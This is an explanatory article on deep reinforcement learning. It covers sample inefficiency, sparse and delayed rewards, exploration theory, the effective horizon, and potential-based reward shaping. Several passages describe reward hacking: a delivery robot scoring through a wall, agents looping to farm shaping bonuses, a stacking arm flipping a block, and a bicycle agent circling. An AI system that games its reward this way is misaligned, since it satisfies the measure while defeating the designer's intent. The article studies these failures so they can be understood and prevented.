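# Sample inefficiency, reward design and delayed rewards in deep reinforcement learning

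## Reinforcement learning and its three difficulties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher ones, without being told which actions are correct. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network of many layers, which lets the program work from raw input such as the pixels of a video game. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists uses including strategy games, robotics, car driving, energy management and steering stratospheric balloons. Developers of large language models now also train them partly with deep reinforcement learning.

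Three difficulties have arisen in most of these uses. The program often needs far more practice than a person would. People find it hard to write a reward that captures what they want. And when a reward comes late, the program has trouble working out which of its many earlier actions led to it.

### The learning loop

For example, a delivery robot in an office building starts at a depot with a parcel, moves along the corridors from junction to junction, and must hand the parcel over at one particular door. It receives a reward of 1 for the handover and 0 for everything else.

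The program that controls the robot is the agent, and the building is its environment. At each junction the agent observes a state (here, the robot's location), picks an action (which corridor to take), and receives a reward and the next state. It picks actions using a policy, usually written π, which gives each action a probability in each state. An episode is one complete attempt, from the depot to the handover or to a flat battery, and the horizon is the number of decisions in it. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next; such a task is called a Markov decision process. The assumption fails if the robot's camera shows only the corridor ahead, because two floors can look alike. The robot then needs some memory of how it got there.

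The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot needs 15 moves to reach the door and hands over the parcel with its next action. With γ = 0.99, the return from the depot is 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. A detour of two moves lowers it to 0.84. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, uses the same two figures to show how discounting favours quicker solutions. With γ = 0.9, the handover is worth only about 0.21 at the depot, and with γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

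As a rule of thumb, a discount factor of γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to looking about T steps ahead, so 0.99 means roughly a hundred steps. The choice of γ therefore limits how late a reward can come and still matter. A designer who wants the robot to plan across a whole working day has to set γ very close to 1, which makes the return harder to estimate because more chance events affect it.

### Learning from predictions and learning from results

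One family of methods learns a value function, V(s), an estimate of the return to expect from state s. The central update is temporal-difference learning:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [ rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ]

The step size α sets how far each correction goes. The bracketed term is the difference between a slightly better-informed estimate, made one step later, and the old one. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, contrasted this with the conventional practice of waiting for the actual outcome and correcting predictions against it. Temporal-difference learning needs only one transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state), so it can learn before the episode ends.

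If all the robot's value estimates start at 0 and α = 0.5, the first successful delivery changes only the value of standing at the door, which rises to 0.5 at the handover. On the second, the value of the junction before the door rises to about 0.25, because the door now has a positive value. The reward's influence moves back one junction per successful delivery, so the estimate for the depot stays at 0 until the sixteenth success.

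A multi-step target speeds this up by adding together several real rewards before using an estimate. With three steps, the depot's value would first change on the sixth delivery. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) describes an Atari-playing agent of the same name that combined six improvements to an earlier agent called DQN (deep Q-network), including three-step targets. When the researchers removed the improvements one at a time, removing multi-step learning was among the changes that hurt performance most, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. This suggests that the slow backward spread of reward seen in the robot example was also a bottleneck in the Atari games.

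An agent of this kind usually chooses actions by learning Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state. It takes the action with the highest Q-value most of the time and a random one otherwise.

The other family adjusts the policy directly. Its basic update is the policy gradient:

θ ← θ + α (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

Here θ denotes the parameters of the policy network, and ∇ ln π is the direction to change them in to make the action just taken more probable. The baseline b is the expected return, often estimated by a learned value function. The difference Gₜ − b(sₜ) estimates the advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

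The basic policy gradient learns from finished attempts and their returns. If the robot never reaches the door, the return is 0, so with a baseline of 0 the update is also zero and the robot learns nothing from the episode. If it reaches the door after wandering through sixty junctions, the update raises the probability of all sixty choices, including those that led it in circles. Averaging over many attempts corrects this, since useful turns appear in successful episodes more often than useless ones, but it takes a great deal of practice. Many working algorithms combine the two families and use a learned value in place of part of the return.

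### Where the experience comes from

The policy gradient above assumes that the current policy chose the actions. Once an update changes the policy, the old episodes no longer represent it, so on-policy methods like this one must keep collecting fresh data. An off-policy method can learn about one policy from data that another produced, such as last week's drives or drives with a person at the controls. DQN keeps the last million transitions in memory and trains on random samples from them. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this more effective reuse of experience as a benefit of off-policy learning. However, off-policy learning can be less stable. Pignatelli and colleagues note that Q-values can diverge when a network learns them off-policy and from its own estimates for later states.

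A separate choice is whether to learn a world model, a simulator that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The updates above are model-free. They estimate how well things go after the robot takes a corridor, without predicting where the corridor leads. With an accurate learned floor plan, the robot could make one real delivery and then simulate thousands more overnight, carrying the value of the handover back to the depot. An inaccurate floor plan would lead it to practise routes that are blocked in the real building.

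### Sparse, delayed, noisy and wrong rewards

A reward can easily be sparse without being delayed, or the reverse, but people often use the two words as if they meant the same thing. The robot's reward on arrival shows why, since it is both.

A sparse reward is zero for almost everything the agent does. For example, a robot might face a panel of 10,000 unlabelled buttons, one of which immediately opens a door and earns a reward of 1. This reward is extremely sparse, with no delay. The robot may take all day to find the button, but once it does, it is clear which press earned the reward.

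A delayed reward arrives many steps after the actions that earned it. Suppose the robot makes a delivery every minute and receives the reward for each one an hour later. The rewards are not sparse, since one arrives every minute, but each comes while the robot is doing something else. This makes it hard to work out which earlier actions were responsible, a problem called credit assignment. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a small task in which the first choice alone determines whether the agent will reach the goal, although the reward comes only at the end. In the office building, this would be a choice between two lifts, only one of which serves the right floor. The robot's later turns also come before the reward, so the order of events doesn't show that the choice of lift was decisive. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote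 in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

A noisy reward varies by chance even when the behaviour stays the same. For example, the recipient might be out one day in five, so that the robot earns nothing for a perfect run. Better behaviour still earns more on average, so the robot can learn from repeated deliveries, but halving the error in an estimated average takes four times as many. Noise also makes delayed rewards harder to learn from, because more chance events can affect the reward when the gap between action and reward is longer.

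A wrong reward favours, on average, behaviour the designer did not want. Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded when the scanner at the door reads the parcel's tag, but the scanner can also read it through the wall from the next corridor. A robot that stops in that corridor earns full reward and delivers nothing. An engineer who mistakes a wrong reward for a noisy one will respond with more training, but that will not fix the problem, and a more capable learner will find the spot sooner.

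### How the difficulties feed one another

A robot that is rewarded only for reaching its destination must first get there by chance before it can learn from the reward. The usual way to make this possible is to mix in random actions. DQN began by acting entirely at random and reduced the share of random actions to a tenth over its first four million frames, or more than 18 hours of play at 60 frames per second. This method works poorly when success requires a long sequence of correct choices. Hessel and colleagues give the game Montezuma's Revenge as a clear example, because the player must carry out many actions before collecting any reward.

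The obvious remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards so that the agent can learn before its first success. The robot could receive a small reward for every metre it moves closer to the door. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the general version, in which the reward depends on how similar the current state is to the goal, instead of appearing only at the goal. The agent can then learn from almost every move.

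But closeness is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for delivery, and a robot can get closer to the door without getting any closer to delivering the parcel. If a glass wall blocks the straight line to the door, the robot can collect most of the available reward by pressing itself against the glass, while the detour through the lobby scores worse for the first twenty metres. If the designer rewards moving closer but does not penalize moving away, the robot will earn more by rolling back and forth in one corridor than by delivering the parcel. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the stated reward in a way the designer did not intend.

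The designer can patch the reward and try again, or go back to the plain arrival reward, which is much harder to cheat but requires more practice. Delayed rewards therefore leave the designer to choose between shaping, which makes errors in the reward more likely, and training on more experience. How difficult this choice is depends largely on how hard experience is to collect. A million failed deliveries may be a nuisance in a fast simulator, but they are out of the question in a real corridor.

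### Irpan's complaint

Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google Brain, gave the best-known statement of these difficulties in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). When people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it could not, and he estimated that this answer was right at least 70% of the time.

The essay's headline figure comes from the Rainbow experiments. Hessel and colleagues scored their agent on 57 Atari games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the average score of a human expert. Rainbow's median score across the games passed 100% after about 18 million frames, or roughly 83 hours of play, for games that, in Irpan's words, "most humans pick up within a few minutes". The previous best agent had needed 70 million frames, and the original DQN had not reached 100% after 200 million.

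The comparison with people is a little loose and favors the humans, because picking up a game is easier than matching an expert's score. On the other hand, the 83 hours cover only one game. The researchers trained a new agent for each game, and the full set took about a billion frames. The problem was not limited to Atari. Irpan reported that standard tasks with simulated robots took between 100,000 and 10 million steps, even though the agent received the position and speed of every joint and did not have to learn to interpret images. Some runs also failed by chance. On a simple pendulum-balancing task with a well-shaped reward, three of Irpan's ten runs failed, and only the random seed differed between them. Having to repeat every experiment several times multiplies the amount of experience needed.

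The essay's most instructive example of reward design is a robot arm that Popov and colleagues trained in 2017 to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded the lifting stage by the height of the red block's bottom face, and one policy learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without lifting the block. The designer faces the same dilemma as with the delivery robot. According to Irpan, the designer can reward only the finished stack, which often gives the agent too little to learn from, or keep adding and adjusting reward terms until the right behaviour appears, which he called "a very unfulfilling fight".

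Irpan also listed the conditions under which deep reinforcement learning had worked, which are roughly the opposites of the three difficulties: nearly unlimited experience, a clean reward that the agent cannot game (such as winning or losing a match), and, where shaping is unavoidable, frequent rewards that come soon after the actions. Irpan acknowledged that the essay is selective. It usually cites papers for their failures and leaves out their successes, and several of the stranger anecdotes are secondhand. The essay is good evidence that such failures were familiar to people in the field, though not of how often they happened.

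Irpan did not think the limits were permanent. He hoped that agents could learn models of their environments, since a standard search method easily outscored DQN when it could try out moves in the Atari emulator itself, which gave it a perfect model. He also hoped that good priors, or knowledge from earlier tasks, would spare agents from starting with nothing. His essay ended by telling readers to ask again in a few years. Results and methods have since changed. *CURL* (2020) records that by 2019 van Hasselt and colleagues had retuned Rainbow for a budget of only 100,000 interaction steps, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* now treats Rainbow as one stage in a history that continues to reasoning models.

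## Theory: how many attempts a rare reward can cost

Theorists use a toy problem called a combination lock to study how long an agent may have to search for a sparse reward. Suppose the delivery robot must pass 20 junctions with two corridors each. At every junction, one corridor leads onwards and the other to a loading bay, where the robot stays until the next attempt. It earns a reward of 1 only if it picks the onward corridor all 20 times.

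With A actions to choose from at each of T steps, a random sequence succeeds with probability A⁻ᵀ. The robot's chance is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so it needs about a million random attempts on average to make its first delivery. One more junction would double this number. With four corridors at each junction instead of two, it would be about a trillion.

### The worst case

Some tasks are this hard for every algorithm, as Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove. They consider deterministic tasks, in which an action in a given state always has the same result. N is the number of steps after which an algorithm has at least an even chance of returning the best policy. One algorithm solves every such task with

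N ≤ T⌈Aᵀ/2⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Conversely, for every algorithm there is some task on which

N ≥ T(⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ − 1).

For 20 two-way choices, both expressions come to about 10.5 million steps.

The upper bound comes from exhaustive search. An algorithm that shuffles all the possible sequences, tries half of them and keeps the best has an even chance of having tried the right one. The lower bound comes from an example in which every sequence of turns through a building ends in its own room, and only one room contains a reward. Each failed attempt rules out one room but doesn't show which of the others has the reward. Until the algorithm has searched about half the rooms, it is more likely than not to name the wrong one.

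### Exploring on purpose

The building in the proof has as many rooms as there are sequences, but the robot's route has only 21 places, which are the 20 junctions and the loading bay. If the robot can recognise these places, it can record which corridors it has tried. On each attempt it can follow the route it already knows and then try a new corridor.

This removes the exponential growth. In a deterministic task, the robot needs to try each action in each state only once. With S states and A actions, there are S × A such pairs. Every attempt tests at least one new pair and lasts T steps, so the total is at most S × A × T steps. For the robot, that is 21 × 2 × 20 = 840 steps, or 42 attempts. The algorithm R-MAX achieves this bound by treating every untried action as if it led to the highest possible reward, a principle called optimism.

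*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a combination lock to show that an agent that explores by taking occasional random actions can have regret that grows exponentially with the horizon. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. The regret can grow this fast because an agent that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess all the right actions at once. Optimism keeps the regret polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon, even when actions have random results. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the best possible worst-case regret after N steps as roughly √(T·S·A·N), so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as N grows.

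### Why images and text make this harder

A robot can count its visits to a junction only if it recognizes the junction when it returns. With only a camera, it will never get exactly the same image twice, because the light, the angle and the people in the corridor will differ each time. If each image is treated as a separate state, the number of states, S, becomes astronomically large, and the robot counts every visit as its first. Text poses the same problem, because almost any long passage is new.

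*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this. In its version of the combination lock, each underlying state produces observations from an exponentially large set that the learner does not know in advance. The learner probably never sees the same observation twice, so it cannot tell where it is or whether it has already made a mistake. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) describes a lock that cannot be learned efficiently even when attempts can start partway along the route. The learner can infer essentially nothing about the right sequence from the transitions it observes, so it has to find the sequence from the rewards.

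*PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) presents a more encouraging result, an algorithm that learns near-optimal behaviour from a polynomial number of samples, provided that the transitions are deterministic. The algorithm starts with a set of candidate functions, and the number of samples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of this set. However, it has to enumerate the candidates, which is intractably slow.

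These results are compatible because they assume different amounts of prior knowledge. In the 2026 lock, the set of possible mappings from observations to states is so large that even its logarithm grows exponentially with the horizon. The problem is much easier for an agent that starts with good information about which differences between images matter. An agent can also acquire this information by learning which observations belong together while it explores. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) develops an algorithm that does this, HOMER, and tests it on a "diabolical combination lock" with ten actions and high-dimensional observations. Random actions would find the lock's best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the smaller rewards along the way lead the agent away from it.

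### Do longer tasks need more attempts?

In the combination lock, each extra step adds a junction, so the number of states grows with the horizon. A heating controller, by contrast, may make thousands of decisions while moving among the same ten temperatures. It is less obvious that such a task should need more attempts just because each attempt lasts longer.

In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed must grow at least polynomially with the horizon. All the algorithms known at the time fitted this pattern. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) refuted the conjecture with an algorithm for which the number of episodes grows only polynomially with the logarithm of the horizon. The algorithm saves the observed results of each action in each state. To evaluate a new policy,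 it simulates an episode from these saved results, using each one only once, and returns to the real environment if the results are too likely to run out. Longer episodes also supply more results to save, so long tasks look easier when measured in episodes than in steps.

Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, then removed the dependence on the horizon completely, but the number of episodes in their bound grows exponentially with the number of states. The strongest result so far comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they bound the regret after K episodes by

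√(S·A·K) + S⁸A³.

The bound does not depend on the horizon. Once K is large enough for the first term to dominate, the bound matches the best possible one for tasks with a single decision per episode.

These theorems need strong assumptions. The agent must be able to recognise each of a finite number of states, the environment must behave the same way at every step, and the rewards in an episode must be nonnegative and add up to at most 1. Zhou and colleagues note that if the environment's behaviour can change from step to step, growth with the square root of the horizon is generally unavoidable. The second term can also be very large. For the robot's 21 states and two actions, S⁸A³ is about 300 billion. Because the robot can lose at most 1 per episode, the bound is uninformative until it has made hundreds of billions of attempts, even though systematic exploration solves this task in 42.

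*Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends the approach to tasks that are linear in a fixed set of features. This setting is still far from a neural network learning from pixels, where noise and accumulated errors can also make long delays harder to learn from. But the theorems do show that a long horizon alone does not make a task need more attempts. The combination lock is hard because only one sequence earns a reward and the number of possible sequences multiplies at every step.

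### The effective horizon

Popular deep reinforcement learning algorithms solve many tasks with dozens of decisions and fail on others. The worst-case theorem does not explain their successes. These algorithms explore largely at random and keep no record of which states they have visited, so according to the theorem such tasks should be hopeless for them.

To find out what separates the two groups, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic tasks. It contains 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen video games and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. They enumerated every reachable state of each task, in some cases tens of millions, to calculate the best policy exactly. To keep this feasible, they limited the tasks to between 10 and 200 decisions, and in most Atari games the agent makes only two decisions a second.

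They noticed that it often pays to judge an action by what happens if one behaves randomly afterwards. In about two-thirds of the tasks, always taking the action with the highest average return under random play gives an optimal policy. They turned this into a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which works as follows:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, run m episodes that begin with it and continue with random actions.
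3. Average the returns, find the sequence with the highest average, and permanently adopt its first action.
4. Repeat from the next step, replaying the actions adopted so far, until the end of the task.

GORP makes T decisions. For each one it tries Aᵏ sequences, with m episodes of T steps each. The total is

T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × A^(k + log_A m).

The effective horizon H is the smallest exponent k + log_A m that gives GORP an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For example, suppose a task has 20 two-way choices, and GORP can solve it by looking one step ahead with 64 random episodes per action. Since 64 is 2⁶, the effective horizon is 1 + 6 = 7. GORP then needs 400 × 2⁷, or about 51,000 steps, compared with 10.5 million in the worst case.

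### Late rewards and all-or-nothing rewards

Three toy cases in the paper show what makes the effective horizon long, and they are easy to work out for the robot with 20 junctions.

If only the full correct sequence earns a reward, a right first turn followed by random turns succeeds on average once in 2¹⁹ (524,288) attempts, and a wrong first turn never succeeds. GORP therefore needs hundreds of thousands of episodes to distinguish the two corridors, and the effective horizon is about 20, the same as the real horizon.

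Now suppose the robot earns 1 at every correct junction until its first mistake. A correct first turn guarantees a return of at least 1, while a wrong one gives 0. One random episode per corridor is enough to tell them apart, so the effective horizon is 1 and GORP needs only 800 steps.

Finally, suppose the robot receives the same total reward as a lump sum at the end of the episode. GORP uses only this total, so it still needs 800 steps.

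In both the first case and the last, the robot receives nothing until the end, but a robot that gets three junctions right and then goes wrong earns 3 under the lump-sum scheme and 0 under the all-or-nothing one. Delaying a reward need not make a task exponentially hard if the final amount still reflects partial success. Delay can still slow learning less severely, especially for methods that pass value back one step at a time.

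Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a case in which an early reward misleads the agent. A wrong first action gives an immediate reward of 0.75, while the single correct sequence gives a reward of 1 at the end. Random play almost never finds the correct sequence, so the wrong action looks better until GORP searches to the last step.

### The test on 155 tasks

The researchers trained two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a popular policy-gradient method), on BRIDGE for up to 5 million steps per task. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117. The table divides the tasks by whether PPO succeeded and whether the best action under random play was always optimal.

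| Best action under random play is optimal | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks with this property and 29% of those without it. This is a strong association for such a simple property, although 39 of the 155 tasks were exceptions.

The effective horizon also predicts how much training a task needs. Among the tasks that PPO solved, the bound T²Aᴴ had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO took, where 1 would mean that the bound ordered the tasks perfectly. The worst-case bound had a correlation of only 0.24. For DQN, the two correlations were 0.74 and 0.15. PPO's and DQN's training times had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, so the effective horizon predicts each algorithm's training time about as well as the other algorithm's training time does.

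The bound for systematic exploration, S × A × T, ranked the tasks poorly, with a correlation of 0.26 for PPO, although it was typically off by a slightly smaller factor than the effective horizon (20 against 31). PPO does not explore systematically, so there is little reason for the number of states to determine which tasks are hard for it.

For the first 50 decisions of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which lowers the bound to about 180 million steps, and a tighter calculation gives 8.1, which lowers it to about 18 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The bound also depends heavily on the number of actions, because that number is raised to the power of the effective horizon. A 15-decision excerpt from Montezuma's Revenge has almost the same effective horizon, 8.2, but with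 18 actions its bound is more than four trillion steps.

### Predicting the effect of shaping and pre-training

A useful theory should also predict whether a change to the task will help. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with extra rewards for getting closer to the goal, opening doors or picking up objects, using a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. They then compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change.

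The correlations were much weaker here, at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. A simpler measure, which counts how many steps ahead an agent must look if it ignores later rewards, did worse for PPO (0.20) but much better for DQN (0.70). The comparison also includes only tasks that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so it leaves out the cases designers care about most, in which shaping turns failure into success or the reverse. The effective horizon explains why shaping can help, but these results are too weak for a designer to rely on it when choosing between rewards.

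The same framework can cover pre-training, because GORP can continue its episodes with a trained policy instead of random actions. In the combination lock, a policy that picks the right corridor 90% of the time would complete all 20 junctions in 12% of attempts, compared with one in a million for random actions. The researchers tested this on 82 tasks, starting PPO from policies that had learned from human Atari play or from other Procgen levels. The predicted and actual changes in training time had a correlation of 0.57.

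### Limits and random outcomes

Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete model of the task, which is already enough to compute the best policy. The effective horizon is therefore more useful for explaining results than for predicting them. BRIDGE also leaves out tasks with more than 100 million states, including most of the long, complicated problems people want to solve.

A more basic limit is that GORP learns each step separately and cannot apply a skill from one situation to another. In a 30-decision excerpt from Pong, the effective horizon gives a bound of about 5 billion steps. GORP took more than 80 million, while PPO and DQN each took fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to hit the ball and then reused that skill in later rallies. If so, generalisation, which the theory does not account for, made learning at least 160 times faster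 in this task.

GORP also depends on replaying a fixed list of actions, which fails if the same actions can have different results. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a related algorithm, SQIRL. SQIRL trains a neural network to predict the return of random play from any state and action, rather than averaging returns from a single state. It then improves these predictions by looking a few steps ahead. The stochastic version of the effective horizon is k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest gap in predicted return between the best action and the next best. Telling apart two averages that differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, so a smaller gap requires more samples.

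To test this, the researchers gave every action in BRIDGE a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. PPO solved 96 of the 155 modified tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP only 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed. Its training times correlated with PPO's at 0.83, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN. This is good evidence that random exploration with a short lookahead accounts for much of what these algorithms achieve, even when outcomes are random. However, SQIRL benefited from a search for the best k and m for each task, and the researchers present it as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning, not as a practical replacement for PPO or DQN.

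## Theory: what a reward function can say and when extra rewards are safe

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it received a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

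### Why a loop can pay

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the fault with a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Every move gives a reward of -1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. Rewards are not discounted. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward before the move into the goal.

A step forward now gives a reward of 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip between two neighbouring positions adds 1 to the total. The agent can therefore always increase its total reward by making another round trip before reaching the goal.

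Discounting limits the total reward an agent can get from repeating a loop, but the limit may be too high to discourage looping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate this limit for a small grid world with a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. Moving back and forth once between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns about 0.118. With a discount factor of 0.99, doing this forever is worth 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, roughly what the agent would get for reaching the goal. In 20 training runs with a bonus of this type, no agent learned the task.

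### Potential-based shaping

The natural repair is to charge the agent for moving away as much as it earns for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly what form this has to take. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

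The potential works like altitude. The agent earns reward for climbing and loses reward for descending, and a loop returns it to its starting height. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

The proof takes a few lines. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

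Every potential between the first and the last appears twice in the sum with opposite signs, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent's actions don't affect. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

In Klassen's example, suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 0. The table compares this with the original rewards and the one-sided bonus.

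| | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for moving forward | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step forward, before the last | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Each step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Last step, into the goal | +100 | +100 | +91 |
| Total for the direct route | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| Total with one extra round trip | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| Total with 100 extra round trips | −103 | 206 | −103 |

The agent still gets extra reward at each early step, but at the end it loses the 9 points it gained for height. The totals equal the original ones because the starting position has a potential of 0. With any other starting potential, every total would shift by the same amount.

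Ng and colleagues also proved that an added reward without this form can make a worse policy look best in some task. The designer therefore needs to know more about the task to show that such a reward is safe.

### The end of the episode

Ignoring the condition on the final state can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an episode can end in either of two states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1. This happens because shaping leaves a term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), that depends on where the episode ends. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an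 episode stops, including when it runs out of time.

This restores the guarantee, but it can produce strange rewards. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested agents on a grid containing lava. They set the potential to minus the distance from the goal, scaled to rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so its potential must also be 0. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

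The theorem still holds. Over a full episode, the agent receives the same total shaping reward whether it dies or succeeds, and it receives the task's own reward only if it succeeds. But an agent that has not yet found the goal has never received the task's reward, and a potential based on straight-line distance more than doubled the deaths in early training. Adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state would turn the reward for stepping into lava into a penalty, but it would also penalise the final step into the goal. An unchanged best policy does not guarantee safe behaviour while the agent is learning, which matters a great deal when the hazard is real, such as a staircase.

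### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping does during learning by comparing two agents that each keep a table of Q-values. One starts with some set of values and receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its starting values are higher by Φ(s) in each state s.

Suppose both agents experience the same transition. The first agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

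r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Regrouping the terms gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which is the second agent's correction. The two tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s). Since this difference is the same for every action in a state, it has no effect on which action looks best. Agents that choose by comparing Q-values, with or without occasional random actions, will behave in the same way.

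A potential is therefore a first guess at the value function, so the designer must already know roughly which states are good. The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state. With it, every optimal action has a shaped value of 0 and every suboptimal action has a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew these returns would have little reason to train an agent. Ng and colleagues instead estimated them for a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and moves go as intended about 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

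*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that even the ideal potential can fail to help if all Q-values start at zero, because an optimal action then looks no better than an untried one. If Q-values start slightly below zero, an optimal action looks better than untried ones as soon as the agent tries it.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that shaping and better starting values have the same effect only under unrealistically strict conditions. This objection seems too strong for agents that store values in a table, because two agents that behave alike will also have the same experiences. It is more convincing for neural networks, where one update changes the estimates for many states at once. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, for instance, the agent saw only a small area around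 itself, while the potential depended on its position in the whole grid, so the value network had to account for a potential that it could not work out from its input.

A poor first guess can be worse than none. Wiewiora notes that an agent may need exponentially long to find a goal if the starting values are too low, whereas optimistic values keep the time polynomial in deterministic tasks. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. For example, if the potential for the delivery robot at the glass wall is based on straight-line distance, pressing against the glass is no longer the best policy, but the detour through the lobby still begins with a run of penalties. The robot may therefore take a very long time to discover that the detour is worth it.

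Some researchers now use a model to produce the initial potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this and keeps improving the potential during training. It relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee can still hold when the potential changes. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) is more cautious, because the classical theorem covers a fixed potential, and common features of deep reinforcement learning, such as replaying old transitions or rescaling rewards, add further conditions. For example, a stored reward that the agent computed with an earlier potential will not cancel against one computed with the current potential.

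Language models can also write whole reward functions, which may not have the potential-based form, so *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) claims no guarantee for the rewards it generates. It warns that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score highest. For example, a delivery robot given a large bonus of this kind for visiting the lobby will go there even when its parcel is for the room next door.

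### Tasks that no reward can express

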